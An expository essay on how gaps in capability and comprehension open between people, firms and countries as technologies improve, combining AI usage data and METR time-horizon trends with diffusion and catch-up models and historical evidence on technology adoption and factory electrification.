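# Inequality of capability and comprehension during rapid technological change

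## Capability, comprehension and the kinds of gap between people

When a technology improves quickly, people who adopt it early and use it well can, for a time, do and understand things that others cannot. Sociologists have studied how new tools spread, and who gets them late, since at least the 1960s. AI's rapid improvement has made the subject more urgent, because large differences now appear even among people who use the same product.

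Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) gives a mild example of the gap, in two people who subscribe to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Kirby Plessas uses it, along with Google's Gemini, to plan family parties and adjust cocktail recipes, and once used it to diagnose a problem with a wine cooler's motherboard. Jim Arnold, who is preparing for a possible move from Los Angeles to Mexico, built a version of ChatGPT called Francisco that works as a Spanish tutor. Francisco holds spoken conversations with Arnold and corrects mistakes. Arnold also set it to speak slowly and wait longer before replying, which leaves time to find the right word. Plessas and Arnold belong to a small minority, since only about 2.9% of US consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026, according to *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026). Use also varies widely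 among people who pay the same price. Heavy users draw on seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user on the same plan, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026).

### Having one without the other

Capability is what a person, organisation or country can get done with the tools it has and knows how to use. Comprehension is understanding what a technology can do, why its results hold and what follows from them. The two usually grow together and are easily confused, but it is possible to have one without the other.

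In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave ChatGPT a problem that had been open for 60 years and got back a proof from a single prompt. The problem concerns primitive sets, collections of whole numbers in which no member divides evenly into another. The mathematician Paul Erdős gave each set a score, and guessed that the highest possible score falls to exactly one as the numbers in the set grow towards infinity. Price knew none of this history, and said in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, "I didn't know what the problem was." Price sent the result to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate, who saw that it was special and alerted the experts.

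Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University was one of the mathematicians who had already tried the problem. Lichtman had proved a closely related conjecture of Erdős's in a 2022 doctoral thesis and knew the area about as well as anyone, but got stuck on this question. Lichtman had comprehension without capability, and that comprehension was still useful after the model produced a proof. Lichtman described the model's raw output as "quite poor", and it took an expert to work out the argument. Lichtman and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, have since shortened the proof so that its main idea is easier to see.

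The definition above counts tools as part of what a person can do, so it credits Price with the capability, though some readers will want to credit the model instead. This seems the right choice for a study of inequality, because what people can get done with their tools affects their work and income. But Price's expensive subscription was a gift from an AI researcher, and capability of this sort can disappear when a subscription lapses, unlike Lichtman's understanding of primitive sets.

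### Three things that comprehension can mean

Price's case also shows that knowing what a technology can do is a different kind of comprehension from understanding a particular output. Price knew the technology was worth trying on unsolved problems, but did not understand the proof.

Many people have an outdated or incomplete picture of AI for ordinary reasons. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the text version. When asked, it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. People might reasonably expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the cleverest one, but anyone who judged AI by it would have had a picture about two years out of date. Willison was responding to a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed that the free voice mode failed at very simple questions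 while OpenAI's best paid coding model could spend an hour restructuring a code base. Karpathy suggested that coding had advanced so fast partly because a computer can automatically check whether code passes its tests, which suits training by reward, while the quality of writing is much harder to score. He added that coding is more valuable to business customers, so AI developers assign more people to it. If that is right, a novelist and a programmer with identical subscriptions could form quite different views of AI, and each could be correct about the part they had seen.

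A third kind of comprehension is understanding how the technology will affect society, including jobs, schools, prices and the balance of power between states. People do not gain this understanding simply by using the technology heavily. In February 2026 the investor Matt Shumer published a very widely read essay arguing that AI was coming for any job done in front of a computer. The evidence was largely Shumer's own experience of describing an app and having the AI write tens of thousands of lines of code and then test the result. *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that some experts doubted even this account, partly because the essay was vague about the model and the app. Even if the account was accurate, whether AI will take most desk jobs also depends on what employers do, what the systems cost to run, how demand responds and what the law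 allows, and nobody learns those things by watching a model write code. A labour economist who seldom uses a chatbot might judge the effect on jobs better than Shumer, but might equally get it wrong by underrating what the model can do.

### Diffusion, the S-curve and the frontier

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time. Everett Rogers, who set out the standard theory in 1962, treated it as a social process: people hear of an innovation from others who already have it, and some act on the news sooner than others. Rogers sorted people by when they adopt. Dolničar (2008), in *Application of an integral methodological approach to measuring the dynamics*, gives a worked example. Suppose that the average person adopts some technology in 2008, and that adoption dates form a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of three years. Rogers's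 categories then fall as follows:

- innovators, the first 2.5%, adopt before 2002;
- early adopters, the next 13.5%, adopt between 2002 and 2005;
- the early majority, 34%, adopt between 2005 and 2008;
- the late majority, another 34%, adopt between 2008 and 2011;
- laggards, the last 16%, adopt after that.

The boundaries between adopter categories are set by arithmetic, although the names sound like personality types. If a technology's adoption follows a bell curve, the first 2.5% of people to adopt it count as innovators, whoever they are.

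The total number of adopters, plotted by year, traces an S-curve. It rises slowly at first, when there are few users to imitate, is steepest when half the population has adopted, and flattens as non-users run out. Real technologies depart from this shape fairly often. Dolničar cites the political scientist Pippa Norris, who argued that new media in developing countries spread slowly and steadily, without the steep middle.

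If two groups follow the same S-curve a few years apart, the gap between them opens, peaks and then closes without intervention. Norris called this normalisation. In the alternative, stratification, the later group levels off at a lower point and some of the gap is permanent. Dolničar, Prevodnik and Vehovar (2014), in *Measuring the Dynamics of Information Societies*, treat the choice between these two models as the main question to settle before claiming that a divide is closing. It is hardest to settle early on, when people most want to know, because the level at which a curve will flatten is almost impossible to predict from its first few years.

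Another reason to be cautious about assuming that gaps close as a technology spreads is that adoption curves record only whether people have it. Adoption cannot exceed 100%, so latecomers catch up partly because the leaders cannot go any higher. Performance has no such built-in limit. The frontier, meaning the best performance anyone has reached with a technology at a given time, can keep moving long after everyone has adopted it, so people who all own the technology can still differ widely in how far behind the frontier they are. Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, makes a version of this point about AI. Sidley argues that the early internet divided people who had a connection from those who did not, and that most people did much the same things once online, whereas AI divides people who treat it as a fluent search bar from those who use it as a toolkit for many kinds of work. This perhaps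 understates the differences among early internet users, some of whom, as Sidley concedes, were already better than others at finding things, but it does identify the kind of gap that adoption figures miss.

### Lag, difference and ratio

Whether a gap is growing depends on how one measures it. The absolute gap is the leaders' figure minus the followers', and the relative gap is one figure divided by the other. The time lag is how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level. *Different Statistical Measures Provide Different Perspectives on Digital Divide* (Sicherl, 2003) proposed this measure as a new way to read data over time. Dolničar and colleagues use illustrative figures in which 40% of Danes and 10% of Slovenes have internet access, so the absolute gap is 30 percentage points and the relative gap is four. If Denmark passed 10% seven years ago, the time lag is seven years.

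These measures can give three different results at once. Dolničar gives the following hypothetical figures for the share of each of two groups that has adopted a technology.

| Year | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio of A to B | B's time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 2.0 | unknown |
| 2004 | 15% | 10% | 5 points | 1.5 | 1 year |
| 2006 | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 1.33 | 2 years |
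| Trend | | | unchanged | narrowing | widening |

The lag doubled even though group B stayed five percentage points behind group A throughout. Group B reached 10% in 2004, one year after group A, and 15% in 2006, two years after group A. The lag grew because group A slowed down, taking two years to gain five points when it had earlier taken one. A lag therefore depends on the leaders' speed as well as on the distance between the groups, and it shrinks if the leaders speed up while the distance stays the same.

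The best measure depends on the question. The difference is useful for counting people who go without. The ratio matters more where people compete, since a firm that produces twice as much as its rival has much the same edge whether the figures are 10 and 5 or 1,000 and 500. The lag is useful for things people are waiting for. With the figures above, a government could accurately cite the ratio to claim progress, and its opponents could accurately cite the lag to dispute it. Dolničar and colleagues recommend looking at all three measures together for roughly this reason.

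The lag is very useful for studying comprehension because it can be measured in time, while understanding has no unit of its own. A researcher can say that a person's picture of AI would have been accurate two years ago, but it means very little to say that one person grasps AI 1.7 times as well as another.

Dolničar describes the lag as the time followers will need to reach the leaders' present level, but calculates it as the time since the leaders were at the followers' level. This is a weakness because the two are equal only if followers repeat the leaders' path at the same pace. Software users often do not have to. Someone who first opens a chatbot in December 2026 can start with the current models instead of working forwards from those of 2022, but will still lack the practice that earlier users have had.

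### Who is on each side

The same measures apply to firms and countries as to individuals like Plessas and Arnold. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* finds that the tenth of firms that use its AI most have 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January 2026. Researchers compare countries by their averages, which can mislead. For example, a poor country may gain on a rich one because its own wealthiest citizens have taken up a technology, which narrows the gap between the countries but widens the gap within the poorer one.

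Companies that build AI belong in a separate category because they can use a system before anyone outside has it, and they know it well. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1% of users inside the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of work by its coding agent in a single day. This is possible because one person can run many agents in parallel. These hours measure how much the agent was used, but are little evidence of how much of its work was good.

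The final gap is between people and AI systems, and which side is ahead depends on the ability being compared. On the Erdős problem, the model was better than the specialists at finding the route but much worse at explaining it. Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard sequence of moves, while the model applied a formula that was well known in related parts of mathematics but that no one had thought to try there.

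An intelligence explosion would be a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, driven by AI systems that do the research needed to build better ones. It could widen several of these gaps at once, with the systems outpacing the developers who run them and those developers outpacing the public.

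## When faster progress leaves late adopters further behind

Faster progress can leave late adopters further behind even if their delay in adopting stays the same. Suppose one office always gets new versions of a tool a year after another office does. If the tool barely changes in a year, the delay matters little, but if it becomes ten times as capable each year, the late office always has a version one-tenth as capable as the other's. The eventual size of the gap depends on whether the tool stops improving and whether people who fall behind then start to catch up faster. A few simple models help separate these possibilities.

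### A technology that stops improving

Some technologies are things that people either have or lack, such as a connection to mains electricity. A common model of how they spread comes from epidemiology. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, explain that adoption may depend on contact between people who have the technology and people who do not, much as infection does. This gives the logistic curve, a precise version of the S-curve:

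S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−rt))

Here S is the share of a group that has adopted, t is the number of years since half the group adopted (negative before then), e is about 2.718, and r sets the speed of adoption. With r = 0.3, a group takes about 15 years to go from 10% adoption to 90%, and with r = 1 it takes a little over four.

Now suppose that a second group follows the same curve L years later. The gap between the groups is S(t) − S(t − L), and it peaks midway between the dates on which each group reaches 50%. At that point the formula simplifies to

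peak gap = tanh(rL/4)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, climbs from zero towards one as the number in brackets grows. With a lag of five years, the peak gap is about 36 percentage points at r = 0.3 and about 85 points at r = 1.

The larger gap also lasts less time, staying above ten points for about nine years at r = 1, compared with more than 17 years at r = 0.3. Summed over all years, the gap is 500 percentage-point-years in both cases, because everyone in the late group gets the technology exactly five years after their counterpart in the early group. Those five-year waits are spread over decades when diffusion is slow, but when it is fast, nearly everyone in the late group is waiting at the same time.

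Which is worse depends on what the technology is for. If it saves each user some housework, the total is a fair measure of what the late group loses. If it helps people compete for jobs or customers, a short period when almost everyone in one group has it and almost no one in the other does could be much more damaging, because the late group will not regain some of the jobs and customers it loses.

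The model assumes that both groups end at the same level, which Norris called normalisation, and that the lag stays the same when diffusion speeds up. If the lag fell from 5 years to 1.5 as r rose from 0.3 to 1, the peak gap would stay at 36 points and the total gap would shrink by 70%.

### A frontier that keeps moving

Late adopters of AI are trying to catch up with something that is still improving. Suppose the best performance doubles every d months, and a late group is always using what the leaders used L months ago. The leaders have doubled their performance L/d times since then, so the relative gap is

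ratio = 2^(L/d)

If performance doubles every six months, for example, a lag of 12 months is two doublings and the leaders are four times ahead.

The best-known doubling times for AI come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They track an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 131 days for models released since the start of 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months by November, and that public models had time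 horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

| Lag behind the leaders | Ratio if horizons double every 7 months | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| 24 months | 11 | 102 |

Someone who stayed a year behind would have gone from about 3.3-fold behind to about tenfold behind. To stay at 3.3-fold, that person would have had to cut the lag to about six months. Faster progress hurts people with long lags most, because doubling the lag squares the ratio. Comprehension follows the same arithmetic, so a picture of AI that is two years out of date, like the one people could get from ChatGPT's voice mode, is wrong by a factor of about 11 at the slower pace and about 100 at the faster one.

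In this model, the ratio stays constant as long as the doubling time does, but the absolute gap keeps growing. If the leaders' horizon is ten hours and the followers' is one hour, the gap is nine hours. One doubling later, the gap is 18 hours, although the ratio is still ten.

### Why a tenfold time horizon is not tenfold output

To estimate a time horizon, METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) counts 228 of them in the data behind METR's chart. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The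 horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model's time horizon measures how difficult a task it can manage, not how long it works or how much work it does. AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. A 50% success rate at the horizon does not mean the model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

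A tenfold increase in the horizon could therefore help someone hardly at all or a great deal. Someone who does half-hour tasks may gain little when the horizon goes from 3 hours to 30, while someone with a three-day project may be able to hand most of it to AI. Thomas Kwa, who helped design the measure, warned in a note for METR (2026) that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. Even if a model needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Some tasks are also worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

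Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models interpret images poorly. And METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed one popular benchmark's automatic tests, according to METR's *Notes*.

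These objections weaken the lag formula less than they seem to. If every model's horizon is 50 times shorter on real work than on METR's tasks, the ratio between leaders' and followers' horizons is unchanged. A longer doubling time on real work would change that ratio, and there is some evidence of one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that developers had released about their own staff's use of AI. Agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas projections from benchmark scores gave lengths 41 and 33 times greater. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% task length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implies.

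OpenAI's own numbers look quite different at lower reliability. Between March and October, success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Because agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, the length of task at which they succeed 23% of the time must have more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. These figures are for agents working on their own. An earlier OpenAI report, published in September and covering the months to July, also counted successes in which people had stepped in, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

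If Naam and OpenAI are both right, a year's lag is, for now, a bigger disadvantage for people who can tolerate an agent's frequent failures by checking its work and stepping in than for people who need it to be right nearly every time.

### Followers who speed up as they fall behind

The fixed lag is the weakest assumption in the formula. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, began with such a lag, which only education could shorten, but they thought it unreasonable that the lag should stay the same however profitable the unused techniques had become. A firm has more reason to hurry when it is missing a sixfold improvement than when it is missing a small one.

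In Nelson and Phelps's second model, followers close a fraction of the distance to the frontier each year:

dA/dt = Φ(h) × (T − A)

A is the followers' level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and T is the level at the frontier. h is human capital, which here means education, and Φ(h) is the fraction of the gap to the frontier that followers with that much education close in a year. Nelson and Phelps based the link between education and the speed of catching up on American farming. Better-educated farmers could judge from technical journals which new products were promising, while less educated farmers sensibly waited to see whether their friends succeeded. Nelson and Phelps conceded that some of this correlation might be spurious, since prosperous and progressive families could also afford more schooling.

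Suppose the frontier grows at a steady rate λ. Followers far behind it have a lot of distance to close, so they grow quickly, and they slow down as they get nearer. Eventually they grow at exactly the frontier's rate and the relative distance stops changing. At that point λA = Φ(h) × (T − A), which rearranges to

(T − A) / A = λ / Φ(h)

If Φ is 10% a year and the frontier grows by 2% a year, the steady gap is 2/10, so the frontier is 20% above the followers. With the followers at 100 and the frontier at 120, the followers close a tenth of the 20-point distance in a year, gaining 2 points and so growing by 2%. If the frontier grows by 50% a year instead, the steady gap is 50/10, or five times the followers' level. With the followers at 100, the frontier is then at 600. The followers gain 50 points in a year and so also grow by 50%, but the frontier stays at six times their level.

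In this model, followers' lag shrinks from about nine years when the frontier grows at 2% to about three and a half years when it grows at 50%. But each year of lag leaves them much further behind at the faster rate. If the lag had stayed at nine years with 50% growth, the frontier would have been about 95 times ahead.

The same adjustment reduces the predicted gap for AI. Suppose followers are a year behind when horizons double every seven months, which puts them 3.3-fold behind. If the doubling time falls to 3.6 months, the fixed-lag formula puts them tenfold behind. But if Nelson and Phelps are right that followers catch up faster when they are further behind, the lag falls to about nine months and the ratio settles at about 5.4.

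A gap takes time to reach its steady size. If the frontier's growth jumped from 2% to 50% with Φ at 10%, the ratio would rise from 1.2 to about 1.9 after one year, 3.6 after three years and 5.0 after five. A burst of progress that ended after a year would therefore leave a much smaller gap than the steady-state one.

The model also implies a limit on inequality among the followers. If one group closes 10% of its distance to the frontier each year and another closes 20%, the quicker group's steady lead over the slower one is about 9% when the frontier grows at 2% a year and about 71% when it grows at 50%. That lead never reaches twofold, however fast the frontier moves, because the ratio between the groups cannot exceed the ratio of their values of Φ. Fast progress can thus put almost everyone far behind a few leaders while producing only moderate differences among everyone else. But it still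 makes learning quickly more valuable, and Nelson and Phelps concluded that the return to education rises with the pace of technical progress.

### Followers who lose touch with the leaders

In Nelson and Phelps's model, followers always end up growing as fast as the frontier, because their growth rate rises without limit as they fall further behind. This is hard to believe when the gap is very large. For example, a village school without electricity will not adopt AI tutors any sooner if the tutors improve.

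The version that Benhabib and Spiegel published in 2005 allows for this. In it, the followers' growth rate is

g + c × (1 − A/T)

where g is growth from their own innovations and c is the strength of catch-up, and both rise with human capital. However far behind the followers are, the bracket can never exceed one, so they can never grow faster than g + c. If the frontier grows faster than that, they fall further behind every year. The table compares the two models for followers who do no innovating of their own (g = 0) and have a catch-up rate of 10% a year, with growth compounding continuously.

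| Frontier growth per year | Steady ratio, Nelson and Phelps | Steady ratio, Benhabib and Spiegel |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9% | 1.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | none: the ratio grows without limit |

The models' predictions are nearly the same when progress is slow but completely different when it is fast. Someone who saw followers keep up for decades could therefore easily conclude that they always will, and be wrong once the frontier sped up.

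To tell the models apart, Benhabib and Spiegel looked at countries that were a long way behind. Their 2002 draft compares productivity growth in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, using a measure that leaves out growth due to extra workers and machinery. The model with a threshold fit the data better. To match growth in the United States, a country needed its adults to have an average of about 1.78 years of schooling in 1960. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years.

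This is suggestive, though weaker than it sounds, because Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of data. The 1.78 figure also comes from a version of the estimate that leaves out any growth common to all countries. When they included that growth, they could no longer derive a usable threshold. Xu (2000) provides some separate support in *Multinational enterprises, technology diffusion, and host country productivity growth*. Across 40 countries, Xu found that technology transferred by American multinationals raised productivity growth in developed countries but not in less developed ones, and that a country needed a minimum level of human capital to benefit.

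By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years of schooling because Americans had become more educated, but schooling elsewhere had risen so much that only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger still fell short. "Never catch up" therefore holds only for followers whose human capital stays where it is. The figure of 1.78 years has no direct bearing on AI, but the mechanism may carry over. A faster frontier raises the threshold, so people or countries that once kept pace can fall below it without getting any worse.

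### What would stop the widening

If progress saturated and the frontier stopped moving, followers in both Nelson and Phelps's model and Benhabib and Spiegel's would eventually reach it, however slowly they learned. In figures up to mid-2026, METR saw no sign that growth in time horizons was slowing, and pointed out that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so the data so far are not enough to locate any ceiling. But a particular use can saturate long before the frontier does. Once any current model can adjust a cocktail recipe, someone like Plessas loses little by using last year's.

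Lags could also shrink as fast as doubling times, which would keep L/d, and therefore the ratio, constant. This is easier with chatbots than with most technologies, because a company can upgrade every user on the same day, and falling prices allow people who had been waiting for lower prices to start using them. But an organisation's annual budget does not come round sooner when models improve faster. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI had sped up AI research at the developer Anthropic. If that continues, doubling times may keep shrinking, and lags would have to keep shrinking with them.

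Late adopters sometimes overtake the leaders. Benhabib and Spiegel cite a 1997 model by Aghion, Harris and Vickers in which firms can pay to catch up with their rivals and then pass them. Overtaking is most plausible where the leaders have spent heavily on older methods and are reluctant to abandon them. It changes who is behind but does not necessarily narrow the gap, since the overtaken firm may now be just as far back.

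Finally, the technology might help people learn to use it, which would raise Φ. In Benhabib and Spiegel's model, this stops followers from falling ever further behind only if it lifts g + c above the frontier's growth rate. In Nelson and Phelps's, Φ has to rise in proportion to λ to keep the gap from widening. To keep the frontier only 20% ahead while it grows at 50% a year, Φ would have to go from 10% to 250% a year. (Φ can exceed 100% a year because it applies continuously to the distance that remains.) At 10%, followers take about seven years to close half of the distance to a frontier that stands still. At 250%, they take a little over three months. An AI system that explains itself in ordinary language might help one person learn to use it that quickly, but it is much harder to imagine a hospital reorganising its work that fast.

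## Arrival and depth of use in past technologies

A country can have a technology for decades and still use very little of it. The adoption lag is how long a technology takes to reach a country after its invention, and intensity of use is how much people there go on to use it. Over the past two centuries, the gap in adoption lags between rich and poor countries has narrowed, and poor countries now get new technologies only a little later than rich ones. But the gap in intensity of use has widened, and is larger for cars than it was for steamships.

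The main evidence comes from *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), which follows 25 technologies, from the mule spindle (1779) to the internet (1983), in 139 countries. The data are quantities, such as tonnes of steel or numbers of computers, so the figures can keep rising after everyone has adopted a technology.

### Two gaps in one curve

On a logarithmic scale, the curves of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy have much the same shape across countries. Some lie further to the right because telephones arrived later, and some lie lower because people use fewer of them. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used the sideways shift to estimate adoption lags for 15 technologies and found an average lag of 45 years. Comin and Mestieri later added the vertical shift as a measure of intensity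 of use.

In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013) give two examples. Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships ran 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for personal computers ran only 11 years behind that of the United States. But the gap in depth of use was larger for computers. After adjusting for these lags, Britain had about 2.5 times as much shipping as Indonesia relative to GDP, while the United States had about five times as many computers as Vietnam.

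Records often miss the start of a curve, so Comin and Mestieri infer the date of arrival from the way the curve bends. Without its adjustments for income and wages, their equation is

ln(use) = a + bt + c × ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The last term rises quickly at first and then flattens, adding a tenth as much to annual growth 50 years after arrival as after five. A curve that is still bending sharply therefore belongs to a recent adopter. Once the bend has faded, the countries' curves run parallel, and the distance between them reflects intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri express this distance relative to the average of 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan.

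In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured how many years countries lagged behind the United States in their use of ten technologies. Across 185 countries, they found that these lags were often as long as the lags in income per person. But their measure combines the effects of adopting a technology late and using it little, which Comin and Mestieri's method separates.

### Shorter lags and wider gaps in use

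The table gives Comin and Mestieri's estimates for some of the technologies. The averages cover all countries with usable estimates, including Western ones.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 years | 71% |
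| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 years | 30% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Adoption lags have shortened everywhere, but fastest outside the West. On the fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere, while one invented in 1983 took about 11 and 14 years. The gap in intensity of use has widened, with non-Western countries at about 55% of the Western level for a technology from 1820 and about 24% for one from 1983.

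The second trend fits the data much less closely than the first. Outside the West, the year of invention explains 41% of the variation in lags (on a log scale) but only 11% of the variation in intensity. The gaps in use are largest for cars, tractors and harvesters, all invented between 1885 and 1912, and are smaller for computers and the internet. "Divergence" therefore describes the change from spindles to cars well, but later changes less well.

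The divergence also occurs between one technology and the next. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) reports that within a typical technology, countries' levels of adoption have converged by about 4% a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. The divergence and this convergence can both be true if each technology follows the pattern Norris called stratification, in which part of the gap is permanent, and if that part has been larger for cars than for ships.

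Some recent technologies still arrive slowly. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, repeated the exercise with 31 technologies and found an average lag of 56 years for solar power, longer than for the telephone. The average for 4G mobile networks was two years.

### How much of the income gap this explains

In 1820, average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. To see how much of this increase could be due to technology, Comin and Mestieri put their estimated trends into a model in which a country's productivity depends on which technologies it has and how intensively it uses them. They assumed that the technological frontier began advancing faster in 1765, the year of James Watt's steam engine, going from a pace that raises incomes by 0.2% a year to one that raises them by 2%.

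A fixed lag creates a larger income gap when the frontier moves faster, so this change alone could make countries' incomes diverge. A country 42 years ahead of another is about 9% richer if incomes grow by 0.2% a year, but 2.3 times as rich if they grow by 2%. Comin and Mestieri ran their model with and without changes in lags and intensity to see what each contributed.

| What changes after 1765, besides the faster frontier | Growth in the West's relative lead, 1820–2000 |
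|---|---|
| Neither lags nor intensity | 2.1-fold |
| Lags only | almost none |
| Intensity only | 3.5-fold |
| Both | 2.95-fold |
| Actual figure | 3.9-fold |

In the nineteenth century, lags and intensity contributed about equally to the West's growing income lead. By 1900 that lead had grown by 32% in the full simulation and by 16% in the one where only lags changed. In the twentieth century, lags fell faster in poor countries, which pushed incomes closer together, but the growing gap in intensity more than offset this effect. Without the growing gap in intensity, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

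Comin and Mestieri conclude that technology accounts for about 75% of the divergence, because the gap grows by a factor of 2.95 in their model, which is about 75% of the actual factor of 3.9. This measure is odd, since a model in which the gap did not grow would score 26%. On a log scale, where no growth counts as zero, their model accounts for about 80%.

### Weak points in the estimates

Comin and Mestieri could use only 65% of their estimates. Most of the implausible ones came from countries whose records begin after the bend in the curve, which is needed to date the technology's arrival. The method also assumes that a given technology's curve bends the same way in every country. When Comin and Mestieri dropped this assumption, they could not reject a common bend in 94% of cases. This is only moderately reassuring, because short, noisy records rarely provide enough evidence to reject an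 assumption. It is more reassuring that the divergence in intensity was slightly stronger without the assumption.

Income also affects technology use, which is a harder problem for the estimates. The main estimates assume that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. If demand rises faster than income, poor countries will appear to use technologies less intensively than expected, when the shortfall is only an effect of low income. In data for the United States, Britain and France, demand rose by about 1.6% to 2% for each 1% rise in income. After correcting for this, Comin and Mestieri still found divergence in intensity, and the simulated income gap grew 2.62-fold instead of 2.95-fold.

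Estimated lags also depend on the date chosen for the invention. Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 37 years for electric cars, but they count from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars were on the road before 1900. The estimated divergence depends on which technologies are included. For inventions before 1990, Fink and colleagues found that intensity of use in developing countries fell by 0.29% for each later year of invention, compared with Comin and Mestieri's 0.50% for non-Western countries. Over a century of inventions, intensity would fall by about 25% at the first rate and 39% at the second.

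Nobody knows why intensity of use diverged, and this is the largest gap in the account. Comin and Mestieri's measure covers anything that hinders a particular technology in a particular country, such as taxes, a lack of credit or, for cars, a lack of roads. They checked, for example, whether later technologies needed more capital, and found no such pattern. Differences between countries do not easily explain the divergence either, because geography has not changed and institutions have become more similar in quality.

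### Factories that needed a new layout

Even within a rich country, decades can pass between a technology's arrival and its effective use. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used the history of electric power to explain why a wave of innovations, including computers, had done so little for measured productivity. In 1900, about two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article about David's work in the newsletter Faster, Please!

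*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what had to change inside American factories. In a typical factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned a metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. The whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in the room.

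Factories probably first used electric motors in 1883, but most early adopters replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mechanical engineer H. C. Spaulding argued in 1891 that manufacturers had not yet seen that electricity could distribute power within a factory as well as deliver it there. Spaulding proposed arranging machines in groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Some firms did this during the 1890s, and a few put a motor on every machine, which let them remove the shafts.

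Fuel savings alone gave factories little reason to hurry to adopt electric motors. Giving each group of machines a motor typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel for power was at most about 3% of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs. The larger gains came from rearranging the factory. With a motor on each machine, managers could arrange machines in the order the work was done and run cranes through the space that shafts and belts had filled. Manufacturers often reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports probably overstate what an average factory would have gained, because they came from firms that had chosen to convert and were describing the results at engineers' meetings.

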